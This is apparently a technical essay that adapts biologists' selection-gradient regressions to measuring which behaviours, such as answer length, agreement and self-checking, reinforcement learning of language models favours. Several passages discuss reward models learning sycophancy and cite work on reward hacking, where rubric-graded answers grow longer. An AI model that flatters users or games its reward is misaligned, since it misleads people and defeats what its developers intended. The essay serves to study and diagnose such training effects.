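In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets, so they did not have to choose the features in advance. They used a language model to describe each feature, then estimated its effect in a separate regression that controlled only for length. The results therefore fall between differentials and gradients, because a feature's estimate can still include the effects of other features that occur with it.

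People's preferences differed greatly between datasets. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit but lowered it in hh-rlhf. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. They doubt that the annotators disliked the topic itself, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

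They acknowledge that such features may not cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn them either way. A reward model trained on the Community Alignment data might give lower scores to answers about sustainability even when the topic is relevant.

#### Is agreement the right trait?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question whether earlier work measured sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They scored answers from three datasets on a seven-point scale for agreement with the user, and judged whether each user's claim was valid. They then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

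| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures resemble selection differentials, since nothing else is held constant. People's overall preference for agreement is weak. In two of the three datasets, it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, while in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) it is stronger for the invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to agree in general. This is a good reason to score agreement with valid claims and agreement with invalid claims as separate traits in a training run.

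We also can't reliably infer the gradient from the written rules behind a set of preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model, Gemma, had expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. One remedy in the paper is to constrain the signs so that no undesirable behaviour can have a positive coefficient. This is sensible for a reward model, but it would defeat the purpose of a selection analysis, which is to find out whether training favours such behaviour.

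Preference regressions also describe a fixed set of answers, often from older models. The checkpoint in training may write answers in which features correlate differently, or in which a feature doesn't vary at all. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can shift the learned reward towards agreement. Similarly, if every rollout on a prompt agrees with the user, that prompt contributes nothing to the gradient for agreement, even if the reward strongly favours agreement.

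### Unmeasured causes of both trait and fitness

If something unmeasured affects both a trait and fitness, the trait will appear to be under direct selection even if changing it would not affect fitness. The hidden quality in Soubki and colleagues' table is an example. If relative fitness rises by 0.20 for each standard deviation of quality, and a trait's correlation with quality is 0.5, a regression that leaves out quality will give the trait a gradient of 0.10.

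In 1992 Mark Rausher argued that the environment often creates this problem in field studies. Plants in rich soil may grow larger and also produce more seeds, so a regression can show selection for large size even if size has no effect on the number of seeds. Their offspring don't inherit the soil, so they may be no larger. *When environmental variation short-circuits natural selection*, by Kruuk, Merilä and Sheldon, discusses two studies showing that such effects can frequently lead biologists to overestimate the strength of selection.

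The remedy is to use genetic covariances. Biologists grow many plants from each of several inbred lines, so that good and bad soil average out within a line, and estimate how far a line's genes for a trait go together with its genes for fitness. These covariances are the genetic selection differentials, s_g. If G is the table of genetic covariances between the traits, then

β_g = G⁻¹s_g

Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows did this for 50 inbred lines of ivyleaf morning glory in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*. They predicted that the plants would evolve to have 8.6 fewer leaves at the end of the season (95% interval 0.3 to 20.9), even though the gradient for final size was almost zero. The predicted loss came from selection on flowering time. Each extra day before flowering lowered relative fitness by 0.099, and the genetic covariance between flowering time and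 final size was 88.4. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 8.7 leaves, which accounts for the whole prediction. The gradients from genetic and ordinary data were very similar, so the environment had caused little bias.

Genetic covariances don't solve the problem of omitted traits. Stinchcombe and colleagues explain that if we leave out a genetically correlated trait, the predicted change is still correct, but the gradients for the remaining traits may be wrong.

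#### What carries over to training

For language models, ω serves much the same purpose as the genetic covariances, because it includes only what the update changed. If events outside the model affect a rollout, the advantage can mislead us in the way Rausher described.

Suppose an agent answers questions with a search engine that is down for 20% of its rollouts. When the search engine works, the agent makes two calls to it and succeeds half the time. When it is down, the agent makes six calls and always fails. The update won't change the average number of calls, because it can't make outages rarer and the agent always makes the same number of calls in a given situation. Regressing reward on the number of calls would still show the success rate falling by 12.5 percentage points with each extra call. The covariance of ω with the number of calls would correctly be zero, apart from sampling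 error, provided we calculate ω from only the tokens the agent wrote. If we used the advantage instead of ω, we would have to compare rollouts separately for when the search engine was working and when it was down.

Using ω does not make the gradients causal. A rollout that begins with a good method may be easier to check and more likely to reach the right answer. The estimated gradient for checking would then include the benefit of the method, even though every rollout answered the same question.

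One way to look for unmeasured causes is to imitate one by removing a measured trait from the regression and seeing how much the other gradients change. Sharma and colleagues did this with each of their features in turn and found that the remaining effects changed somewhat but kept the same general pattern. This is reassuring only if the unmeasured causes are no more important than the measured ones.

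Dobson and colleagues propose another check, which needs no genetic data. If biologists have measured the same animals repeatedly, they can estimate one gradient from differences between animals and another from changes within each animal. If the trait really affects fitness, the two gradients should be about the same.

We could do the same with rollouts that share an opening. Suppose the gradient for checking is 0.20 overall, but 0.35 between the averages for different openings and 0.05 among rollouts with the same opening. Most of the apparent benefit of checking would then come from something in the opening, such as the choice of method. Scoring error could also produce a gap, since it weakens the gradient within openings more than the gradient between averages. Even if the two gradients agree, a hidden cause could be acting at both levels, and only an experiment that changes the trait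 can rule that out.

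## Testing for an intermediate optimum

A directional gradient shows which way training pushes a behaviour, but not whether the push would stop at an intermediate level. The squared terms can help show this, provided the model produces rollouts on both sides of the best level. A negative γ is not enough to establish an intermediate optimum, because it means only that the fitness curve bends downwards on average, and a curve can do that while still rising throughout.

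Fitness has an intermediate optimum if it rises up to some trait value and falls beyond it. To detect one, we need enough rollouts on each side of that value to see both the rise and the fall. This suggests four checks, ordered from least to most demanding.

1. Fit the quadratic regression. γ should be clearly below zero.
2. Find the trait value at which the fitted curve peaks. Its confidence interval should lie inside the observed range.
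3. Fit a flexible curve that could take any shape. It should rise and then fall.
4. Fit one straight line to the rollouts below the peak and another to those above it. The lower line should slope up and the upper one down.

### Locating the peak

The regression uses the same prompt-adjusted scores as before, plus a column of their squares. We have to subtract each prompt's average from the squares too. Otherwise, prompts whose answers vary a lot will have large squares without any difference in average fitness, which dilutes γ. (γ is twice the coefficient that the program prints.)

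The slope of the fitted curve at trait value z is β + γz, so when γ is negative, the curve peaks at

z = −β/γ

Here β has to be the linear coefficient from the quadratic fit, because the β from a linear-only fit can put the peak in the wrong place when a trait is skewed, as length usually is. In the earlier example of a skewed trait, the quadratic fit had β = 0.30 and γ = −0.20, so the curve peaks 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Using the linear-only β of 0.10 would put the peak at 0.5 standard deviations.

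The peak's location also needs a confidence interval. Suppose β is 0.06 ± 0.01 and γ is −0.05 ± 0.015, with independent errors. The estimated peak is then 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and γ is more than three standard errors below zero. The usual approximation for the error of a ratio, which is poor when the denominator is uncertain, gives a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. Fieller's method finds every trait value at which the slope could plausibly be zero, and gives 0.65 to 3.0. Only about one rollout in 700 is above that upper limit, so fitness might be rising across almost the whole range. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, argue that the usual test for a U-shape is flawed, and derive a replacement connected to Fieller's interval.

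Biologists have no agreed definition of "inside the observed range". Phillips and Arnold (1989), in *Visualizing Multivariate Selection*, reserve the term stabilizing selection for peaks near the population mean, but do not specify how near. They also warn that errors in the fitted curve grow with distance from the mean, so a peak calculated outside the data may be far from the real one. Requiring the peak to fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles is a reasonable choice, because at least 5% of the rollouts then lie on each side of it.

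### When fitness only levels off

A parabola that bends downwards has a peak somewhere, whether or not the real curve does. Suppose that a coding model's chance of passing a task depends on how thoroughly it tests its own work, z, measured in standard deviations:

pass probability = Φ(2 + 0.5z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The model passes 84% of the time when z is −2, 97.7% when z is 0 and 99.9% when z is 2. More testing always raises the pass rate, but by less and less as the rate nears 100%.

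If z is normally distributed, the average slope of this curve is 0.0360 and the average curvature is −0.0288. The quadratic regression therefore gives an estimated optimum at 0.0360 ÷ 0.0288 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, with about 11% of rollouts beyond it. With 10,000 rollouts, the 95% interval for the peak would run from roughly 1.1 to 1.5. The result would pass the first two checks, and collecting more data would only narrow the interval around a mistaken estimate. Taking logarithms would not help, because the logarithm of this pass rate also bends downwards everywhere.

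Mistaking a flattening curve for a peak is likely to be the most common false positive in training runs, since any pass rate has a ceiling. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, raises the same objection to practice in the social sciences, where researchers rely almost entirely on quadratic regressions to find U-shapes. A later article, *Two Lines*, gives the example of y = log(x), which flattens but never falls. In some scenarios, the quadratic test wrongly finds a peak in such data 100% of the time.

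An earlier post on Data Colada, a statistics blog, suggests running the quadratic regression, splitting the data where the fitted curve peaks, and fitting a straight line to each part. In the coding example, the pass rate still rises from 99.6% to 99.9% between z = 1.25 and z = 2, so the upper line would slope slightly upwards instead of downwards, and the supposed optimum would fail the test. We should choose the split using half of the prompts and test the slopes on the other half, because choosing and testing on the same data can make a chance dip look real. If the upper slope is close to zero, a narrow confidence interval means that fitness has levelled off, while a wide one means there are too few rollouts above the split to tell.

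A straight line can miss the shape of the relationship, so it helps to fit a flexible curve first. *Nonparametric Estimation of Natural Selection on a Quantitative Trait using Mark-Recapture Data* explains that a fitness surface may have several peaks, valleys and ridges, and that Dolph Schluter introduced cubic splines in 1988 to avoid assuming a shape in advance. A cubic spline joins short curved pieces into one smooth line, and the data determine how much it bends. The University of British Columbia hosts Schluter's program, which can also adjust for one other variable. For rollouts, we can bootstrap whole prompts, refit the spline each time, and count how often it rises and then falls within the observed range.

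*Widespread disruptive selection in the wild is associated with intense resource competition* combines these checks for tadpoles' mouthparts and other feeding traits. It shows a spline with 95% bands for each pond, and marks a pond only if the quadratic fit is significant and fitness has an actual minimum or maximum.

The spline and the two slopes should carry more weight than γ. Among the Soay sheep described earlier, average curvature was close to zero even though the fitted fitness curve had a peak, so a γ near zero does not justify skipping the later checks.

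### When γ misses a real optimum

The sheep's problem can arise whenever the population is some way from the best value. Suppose that fitness follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with its peak at a trait value of 3:

fitness = exp(−(z − 3)² ÷ 6)

The 6 is twice the squared width of the curve, which is 3. Suppose also that the trait is normally distributed with a variance of 1 at every checkpoint, and that its mean moves from 0 to 3 as training goes on. For a fitness curve of this kind, the gradients are

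β = (3 − mean) ÷ (3 + 1)
γ = β² − 1 ÷ (3 + 1)

where 3 + 1 is the squared width plus the trait's variance. The last two columns of the table show where each method puts the peak on the original scale.

| Mean at checkpoint | β | γ | γ − β² | Peak from β and γ | Peak from log fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | +0.31 | −0.25 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | none | 3 |
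| 2 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 3 | 3 |

At the first checkpoint, γ is positive, which looks like disruptive selection even though the fitness curve has a single peak and never changes. The curve is bell-shaped, so it bends upwards on its lower slopes. Fitness rises by 0.15 between z = −1 and z = 0, and by 0.29 between z = 0 and z = 1. Most of the population is on that part of the curve at first, so the average curvature is positive.

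Subtracting β² removes the effect of the distance from the peak. To see why, consider the variance after selection. With a starting variance of 1, the average squared distance from the *old* mean becomes 1 + γ. But selection has also moved the mean by β, and variance is measured from the new mean, so

new variance = 1 + γ − β²

This is 0.75 at every checkpoint in the table (at the first, 1 + 0.3125 − 0.5625). Selection narrows the range of the trait by the same amount throughout, even when γ is positive or zero. An outsider with two checkpoints can look for this narrowing by sampling fresh answers from both and comparing the variance within prompts. But shrinking variance doesn't prove there is a peak, because the pass rate in the coding example would shrink it too.

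Fitting the curve to the logarithm of fitness is a better test far from the peak. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola:

log fitness = −(z − 3)² ÷ 6

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, in this case −1/3, so the quadratic regression finds the peak at 3 from any starting point. For rollouts, the advantage acts as the logarithm of fitness, apart from a scale and a constant, so we can regress the advantage itself on the trait and its square. The unknown scale multiplies both coefficients and cancels when we divide one by the other to find the peak.

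Taking the logarithm of each rollout's ω is riskier. The average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, and the gap grows with the variability of the log-ratios, which is greater for long answers. If each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, 1,000-token answers whose average ω is 1 will have an average log ω of −1.25. The regression would then falsely show selection against length. The log-linear model from Morrissey and Goudie avoids this because it fits the logarithm of *average* fitness at each trait value.

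Even on the log scale, the estimate of the peak at the first checkpoint is an extrapolation, because the peak is three standard deviations above the mean. The estimate is correct only because the example uses an exact bell curve. By the third checkpoint, 16% of rollouts are beyond the peak, so the other checks become possible.

The change of sign in γ also requires strong selection. If selection were a hundredth as strong, as it might be over a single update rather than a long interval, γ would be negative at all four means. So the log scale matters most when the checkpoints are far apart.

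### Other reasons a behaviour stops changing

An intermediate optimum is only one explanation for a plateau. Each of the others should leave a different pattern in the regressions.

| Reason for the plateau | Pattern in the regressions |
| --- | --- |
| Intermediate optimum | β near zero and γ negative, with reward falling on both sides of the current mean |
| No variation left | β and γ both have very large standard errors |
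| Bounded scale | Reward keeps rising up to the limit, where many rollouts pile up |
| KL penalty | The reward and the penalty have equal and opposite slopes |
| Identical rewards | Advantages are zero on most prompts, but gradients may remain on the rest |
| Opposing selection | β is near zero overall, but positive on some prompts and negative on others |
| Lost correlation with reward | β and γ are near zero, although the trait and the reward still vary |
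| Slower learning | Gradients from the advantage are unchanged, but ω is close to 1 for every answer |

Variation in a trait can shrink quickly during training, which makes γ harder to estimate. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), one run rewarded correct answers whose lengths differed from the average, and the standard deviation of length stayed between 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. Without that reward, the standard deviation fell to 600–800 tokens and average length dropped to about 1,000. The standard error of γ, measured per squared token, grows as the trait's variance shrinks. At a standard deviation of 700 tokens instead of 1,300, it is about 3.4 times as large, and we would need about 12 times as many rollouts to get the same precision. Sampling at a higher temperature can restore some of the variation, but the gradients would then describe a slightly different population.

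The usual bound on length is a cap on the number of tokens. *Residual Advantage* (2026) shows how this can affect an average. Correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while incorrect ones grew until they fluctuated mostly between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. The reward penalized length only in correct answers, so it did not oppose the growth of incorrect ones. Answers cut off by the cap will usually fail, which creates a real peak in reward just below it. To test whether the content of the answers also favours an intermediate length, we can generate a sample with a higher cap and see whether the peak moves.

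A KL penalty can stop a model well short of the optimum. Suppose the trait is normally distributed in the reference model, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the reward divided by the strength of the penalty is −(z − 3)² ÷ 6, the same parabola as before. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of this quantity. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.75, so training stops a quarter of the way to the optimum at 3. As in the earlier example of a KL penalty, ω is then 1 for every answer, but a regression of the reward alone would still put the peak at 3.

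As evidence for a best length, Gan and colleagues report that runs with a larger final KL term converged to shorter answers. They treat the KL term as a measure of noise and argue that noisier training favours shorter reasoning. But the same correlation would appear if shorter answers were better and some runs had moved further from the reference model than others. Separate regressions for the reward and the penalty could help to distinguish these explanations.

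Developers may also add an opposing term to the reward on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three versions of a reward. With ordinary GRPO, answers shrank to almost nothing. With a reward for good reasoning but no length penalty, they kept growing. With both the reasoning reward and the length penalty, length stayed within a narrow band. This plateau may well be a real optimum of the combined reward, but it depends on the size of the penalty the developers chose.

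Identical rewards are common once a model is good at its training questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model got 1,148 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. If these were training questions, 89% of them would produce no advantage, and the gradients would depend only on the other 11%. Any estimate of γ should be reported with the share of questions whose answers all received the same reward.

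The training formula can also change a behaviour independently of the reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes changes in length caused by the reward from those caused by a bias in the formula. Tang and colleagues attribute some of the growth in their model's answers to a formula that gives longer answers more credit. This kind of bias would appear in gradients that use ω but not in those that use the advantage, and it could keep length away from the value that the reward favours.

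The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked levelled off long before the model's accuracy did, and it isn't clear why. Accuracy kept improving, so learning probably hadn't stopped and rewards probably hadn't all become identical. The features might have reached intermediate optima, or they might have lost their correlation with reward, which the researchers measured only before training. Their analysis has no squared terms, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

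### Several traits at once

Fitness can appear curved in one trait only because that trait is correlated with another. Suppose that fitness has a curvature of −0.20 in the number of reasoning steps and none in length, and that the two traits have a correlation of 0.7. A quadratic regression on length alone would show a curvature of −0.20 × 0.7² ≈ −0.10 in length. The regression therefore needs squared terms for every trait closely correlated with the one we care about, along with the cross-terms.

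Cross-terms can also hide an optimum or create a false one. Suppose reward is highest when an answer's length suits its number of steps, so padded and cramped answers both do badly. Each trait then has negative curvature, −0.10 in this example, and the cross-term is positive. The shape of the surface depends on the size of the cross-term.

| Cross-term (γ₁₂) | Curvature when both traits rise together | Curvature when one rises and the other falls | Shape |
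| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Peak |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | Ridge |
| 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.25 | Saddle |

Both single-trait curvatures are −0.10 in every row, so they are not enough to show whether the surface has a peak. In the second row, each number of steps has its own best length, but no length is best overall. Phillips and Arnold give the rule for two traits with negative curvatures: the surface is a peak if γ₁₂² is less than γ₁₁ × γ₂₂, a ridge if they are equal, and a saddle if γ₁₂² is greater.

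For more traits, they recommend *canonical analysis*, which replaces the original traits with weighted combinations chosen so that every cross-term is zero. In matrix form,

γ = MΛMᵀ

Each column of M (an eigenvector of γ) contains the weights for one combination, and the matching diagonal entry of Λ (the eigenvalue) is the surface's curvature along that combination. If all the curvatures are negative, the surface has a peak at −γ⁻¹β, which counts as an intermediate optimum only if it lies within the observed data. If some are close to zero, the surface has a ridge and the calculated peak is unreliable.

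Blows and Brooks (2003), in *Measuring Nonlinear Selection*, reanalysed how attractive 251 male guppies were to females, using the areas of four kinds of colouring. None of the four squared coefficients was significant, and the largest was 0.030. But one combination, which set orange and black against fuzzy black and iridescent areas, had a highly significant coefficient of 0.132 (both figures are undoubled). The coefficient was positive, so males at either extreme of this combination were more attractive than a straight line would predict.

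They also collected 19 tables of gradients from seven earlier studies. The strongest curvature had a median of 0.37 for single traits and 0.55 for combinations of traits, and they concluded that biologists had underestimated this kind of selection by a factor of about 1.5. That factor is probably too high. The method searches every direction, including those of the original traits, so the strongest curvature it finds can never be smaller than the strongest among those traits. Random errors in the cross-terms will therefore increase it even when there is no selection on combinations.

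Blows and Brooks suggest testing each combination of traits by putting it back into the regression as a new trait. For rollouts, it is safer to find the combinations using half of the prompts and test them on the other half, because the search picks combinations that show strong curvature in the data it uses. A combination that passes may be hard to interpret, so canonical analysis is most useful for closely related traits, such as length, number of steps and amount of checking.

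### Is there a best answer length?

Answer length is the strongest candidate for an intermediate optimum in language models. When reward depends only on correctness, a graph of accuracy against length for a single question also shows fitness against length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that studies consistently find an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines.

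Some of this evidence is not about selection. *ThinknCheck* (2026) sorted a small fact-checking model's answers into ten groups by length and found that accuracy was highest at intermediate lengths. But the groups contained answers to different questions, and harder questions tend to get longer answers, so this curve is weak evidence of which answers an update would favour. The paper also warns that length does not cause the differences in accuracy.

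Comparisons between answers to the same question are more relevant. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small models and ranked them by length. The first model's fourth-shortest answers were the most accurate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and its second-shortest were the most accurate on MATH, a harder set. Other developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning. Its most accurate answers were the second-shortest on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH.

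The MATH results are hard to interpret because the researchers cut answers off at about 8,000 tokens. Incorrect answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest probably failed because they ran out of room. The cap can't explain the first model's peak on GSM8K, where incorrect answers averaged only 842 tokens. That peak is better evidence of an intermediate optimum, though someone would have to test the slopes on each side to show that it isn't noise. The second model's results count against the idea that training settles on the best length. If it had, the most accurate answers should have been near the middle of the ranking, but they were at the short end.

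*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that performance rose and then fell as answers got longer, in three families of models on a mathematics competition. Lengths were rescaled so that each problem's shortest answer was 0 and its longest was 1. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that the best length differs for each combination of task and model. It suggests that long answers may do worse because they contain backtracking and wrong turns, in which case the length itself would not be the cause. A training update would still make such answers less common.

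Some evidence points to plain directional selection. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excluded answers that were cut off at the length limit and compared the shortest, the longest and a random answer to each question. On mathematics, choosing the shortest improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all the tests, choosing the longest reduced it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The comparison used only three points on the curve, so it could have missed a peak between the shortest answers and the typical ones.

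The most detailed evidence comes from He and colleagues. They grouped questions by how often the model answered them correctly, and measured each answer's length relative to the other answers to the same question. On questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, answers of intermediate length were the most accurate. Accuracy hardly varied with length on hard questions or on easy ones, although very long answers to easy questions were slightly less accurate. The pattern was broadly similar in three models from other families, though clearer in some than in others.

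Part of this peak comes from how they measured length. They standardised lengths using the mean and standard deviation of the *correct* answers only, so correct answers cluster around zero by construction, while incorrect ones can fall anywhere. If a question has three correct answers, none of them can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their mean, so any answer further out must be wrong. The bias should be small on the partly solvable questions, which had at least 17 correct answers each, but using the mean of all the answers would remove it.

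The peak was at or slightly below the average length of correct answers, and correct answers are usually shorter than incorrect ones. The best length was therefore probably below the models' typical length, so β should be negative and training should shorten the answers. When He and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a reward for correctness alone, average length across four tests did fall, by 22% to 30%, and average accuracy rose. However, they cut training answers off at 6,144 tokens, and the untrained models' answers to similar questions averaged about 5,000, so the cap must have penalized some long answers that would otherwise have succeeded.

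An intermediate best length is plausible for questions that a model can partly solve, but there is much less evidence that training converges on it. In other settings, longer answers keep getting higher rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers to medical questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training, and the paper reports no peak.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a quadratic selection regression on training rollouts. The data from He and colleagues would be a good place to start. A reanalysis could measure each answer's length relative to all the answers to the same question, raise the length cap for answers that were cut off, and test the slopes on each side of the peak. It would have to pool many questions, because the pattern for any one question is noisy. On questions where the full set of 16 answers favoured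 either longer or shorter ones, a random eight of those answers favoured the same direction only about three quarters of the time.

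## Working with an unreliable fitness measure

The regressions describe selection according to whatever fitness measure we use, which can be unreliable in two ways. The analyst's record may not match what drove the update, for example because part of the training log is missing. Or the record may be accurate, but the reward may differ from what the developers wanted.

Only errors in the record make the gradients wrong. If a grader gives long answers extra credit for no good reason, training does favour long answers, and a positive gradient for length is the correct result. Finding such biases is one of the main reasons to do the analysis.

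### Errors in the record

Suppose the recorded fitness is w + e, where w is the true fitness and e is the error. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so for one trait

recorded β = true β + Cov(e, z) ÷ Var(z)

The same is true of the squared terms and cross-terms. Each coefficient equals the one from regressing true fitness on the traits plus the one from regressing the error on the traits.

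Noise in the fitness measure doesn't bias the gradients if it is unrelated to the traits, because regressing that noise on the traits would give coefficients that average zero. It only makes the gradients less precise. If the noise has as much variance as the part of fitness that the traits leave unexplained, we need twice as many rollouts for the same precision. Noise in a trait score does bias the gradients, by shrinking them.

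Pass/fail grades are a partial exception, because an error can only lower the grade of a right answer and raise the grade of a wrong one. If F is the share of wrong answers that pass and M is the share of right answers that fail, then

recorded pass rate = F + (1 − F − M) × true pass rate

When both error rates are 10%, every estimated slope and curvature is 80% of its true size. The signs and the location of a peak, −β/γ, don't change as long as the error rates are the same at every trait value.

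Errors that depend on the trait are more serious. If e contains az + bz², the recorded β is too high by a and the recorded γ by 2b. Suppose the reward was correctness minus a length penalty, but the log contains only correctness. If correctness rises by 0.05 for each standard deviation of length and the penalty rises by 0.08, training favours shorter answers, with a slope of −0.03, but the log would show +0.05. Re-running the grader can cause a similar error if its developer has updated it since the training run.

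Which rollouts are missing from the log also matters. If the log contains a random tenth of the rollouts, the gradient estimates are only less precise, but if it contains only the successful ones, every rollout in it has the same reward, so all the gradients are zero.

#### One judge for traits and reward

A judge that rates both a trait and the quality of the answer can create the appearance of selection. Suppose one call to the judge produces both ratings, and some calls give higher ratings than others for the same answer. These differences between calls account for 0.3 of the hedging rating's variance of 1, and each point they add to the hedging rating comes with 0.5 points added to the quality rating. The covariance between the two ratings and the slope are then both 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even if hedging is unrelated to quality.

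Rating the trait in a separate call solves this problem, because the judge's leniency varies independently between calls. It doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to rate formal answers as both more hedged and better. Removing that bias requires a different judge for the traits, preferably from a different developer. If the biased judge also supplied the training reward, training really did select for formal answers, and the mistake is to describe this as selection for hedging.

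#### Repeat grading

Averaging several grades reduces noise. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories and used Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. When Opus graded the same story repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging six grades would reduce this to about 2 points.

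If the training program graded each rollout only once, the update followed that grade, including its random error. The logged grades are therefore better for explaining a particular update, while averaged grades are better for finding out what the grader generally favours.

#### Checking the record against ω

We can calculate ω without knowing the reward, so we can use it to check the recorded reward. For a small update that follows the advantage, the gradients from ω should equal η times the gradients from the advantage, where η is the step size. Suppose the recorded reward gives gradients of 0.10 for checking one's work and 0.05 for length, while ω gives 0.020 and −0.006. If the recorded reward is right about checking one's work, η is 0.2, and ω should have given 0.010 for length. Instead, −0.006 implies a reward gradient of −0.03, so the record is missing a contribution of −0.08 to the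 length gradient, which is the length penalty from the earlier example.

A mismatch could also come from the training formula, or from the model generalizing what it learned on other answers, so this check can't identify the cause. It works best on prompts with short answers, because ω is unreliable for long ones.

### How biologists use stand-ins for fitness

Biologists often have to use survival or mating success in place of lifetime fitness. Svensson explains that lifetime reproductive success is available for only a limited number of species, usually long-lived vertebrates that researchers can mark and follow for life.

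Measuring a single component of fitness can give a misleading estimate of total selection. *Phenotypic selection*, a set of lecture slides by Morrissey, estimates selection on lambs' body mass at 0.39 in one episode of the life cycle and 0.49 in another, for a total of 0.88. A biologist who measured only the first episode would have found less than half of the total. The slides also discuss a plant in which individuals with larger flowers produce more seeds. Counting seeds misses any selection that happens before flowering, because plants that die early never produce a flower to measure. If plants with genes for large flowers die young more often, selection through early survival opposes selection through seed number.

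#### Splitting a gradient in two

Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, proposed a way to use indirect measures of success. In Arnold's example, the length of a snake's jaw bones affects how large an animal it can swallow, which in turn affects its fitness. The effect of jaw length is the product of two slopes:

selection gradient = performance gradient × fitness gradient

The performance gradient is the slope of swallowing ability on jaw length, which biologists can measure in a laboratory. The fitness gradient is the slope of relative fitness on swallowing ability, which requires fieldwork. If a trait affects fitness through several kinds of performance, the total gradient is found by multiplying the performance gradient by the fitness gradient for each kind and adding the results.

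Many biologists have skipped the second slope and treated performance as if it were fitness. Franklin and Morrissey (2017), in *Inference of selection gradients using performance measures as fitness proxies*, worked out when this gives the right answer. Suppose that expected fitness is m + ny, where y is performance divided by its mean. If b is the slope of y on the trait, the true gradient is

β = nb ÷ (m + n)

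This equals b only if m is zero. So the relationship between fitness and performance must be a straight line through the origin. The trait must also affect fitness only through performance. The same conditions apply to quadratic gradients. When the relationship is linear, a high correlation between a stand-in and fitness is no evidence that the gradients are the right size, although researchers often defend a stand-in by reporting that correlation.

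Franklin and Morrissey tested this on *Arabidopsis* plants, using the height of the flowering stem as performance and the number of fruits as fitness. The relationship looked fairly straight and seemed to pass close to the origin, but the intercept m was −2.96 and the slope n was 9.23. Using height in place of fitness therefore gives only 68% of the selection gradient that acts through height. Multiplying the result by 1.47, the slope of relative fitness on relative height, corrects the error.

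| Trait | Height used as fitness | Height gradient × 1.47 | Fruit number used as fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of leaves | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Day the stem appeared | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The correction recovers most of the gradient for leaves but only about two thirds of the gradient for the day the stem appeared. The remaining selection acts through factors other than height.

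#### Benchmark scores as performance

An analyst who doesn't have the training reward may have to use a benchmark score instead. The score then serves as the measure of performance, and the slope of ω on the score is the fitness gradient. Multiplying this gradient by the slope of the score on the behaviour gives the selection that acts through whatever the benchmark measures. The product omits selection that acts through anything else, such as a length penalty.

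We can avoid needing a meaningful zero for the scores by subtracting each prompt's average score instead of dividing by it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how the answers rank. But it does change the ratios between scores. If the average score is 0.5, adding 10 to every score before dividing by the average makes the gradients 21 times smaller.

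Subtracting the average doesn't correct for a curved relationship. If the score rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of the trait, and fitness has a curvature of −0.4 in the score, then fitness has a curvature of −0.4 × 0.5² = −0.10 in the trait. A regression on the benchmark score alone would show no curvature.

### When the reward is not what the developers want

If the record is accurate but the reward is unreliable, we need a second score that we trust more, such as grades from human experts. Experts can't grade every rollout, so we ask them to grade a random subsample. We then fit the same regression to both scores.

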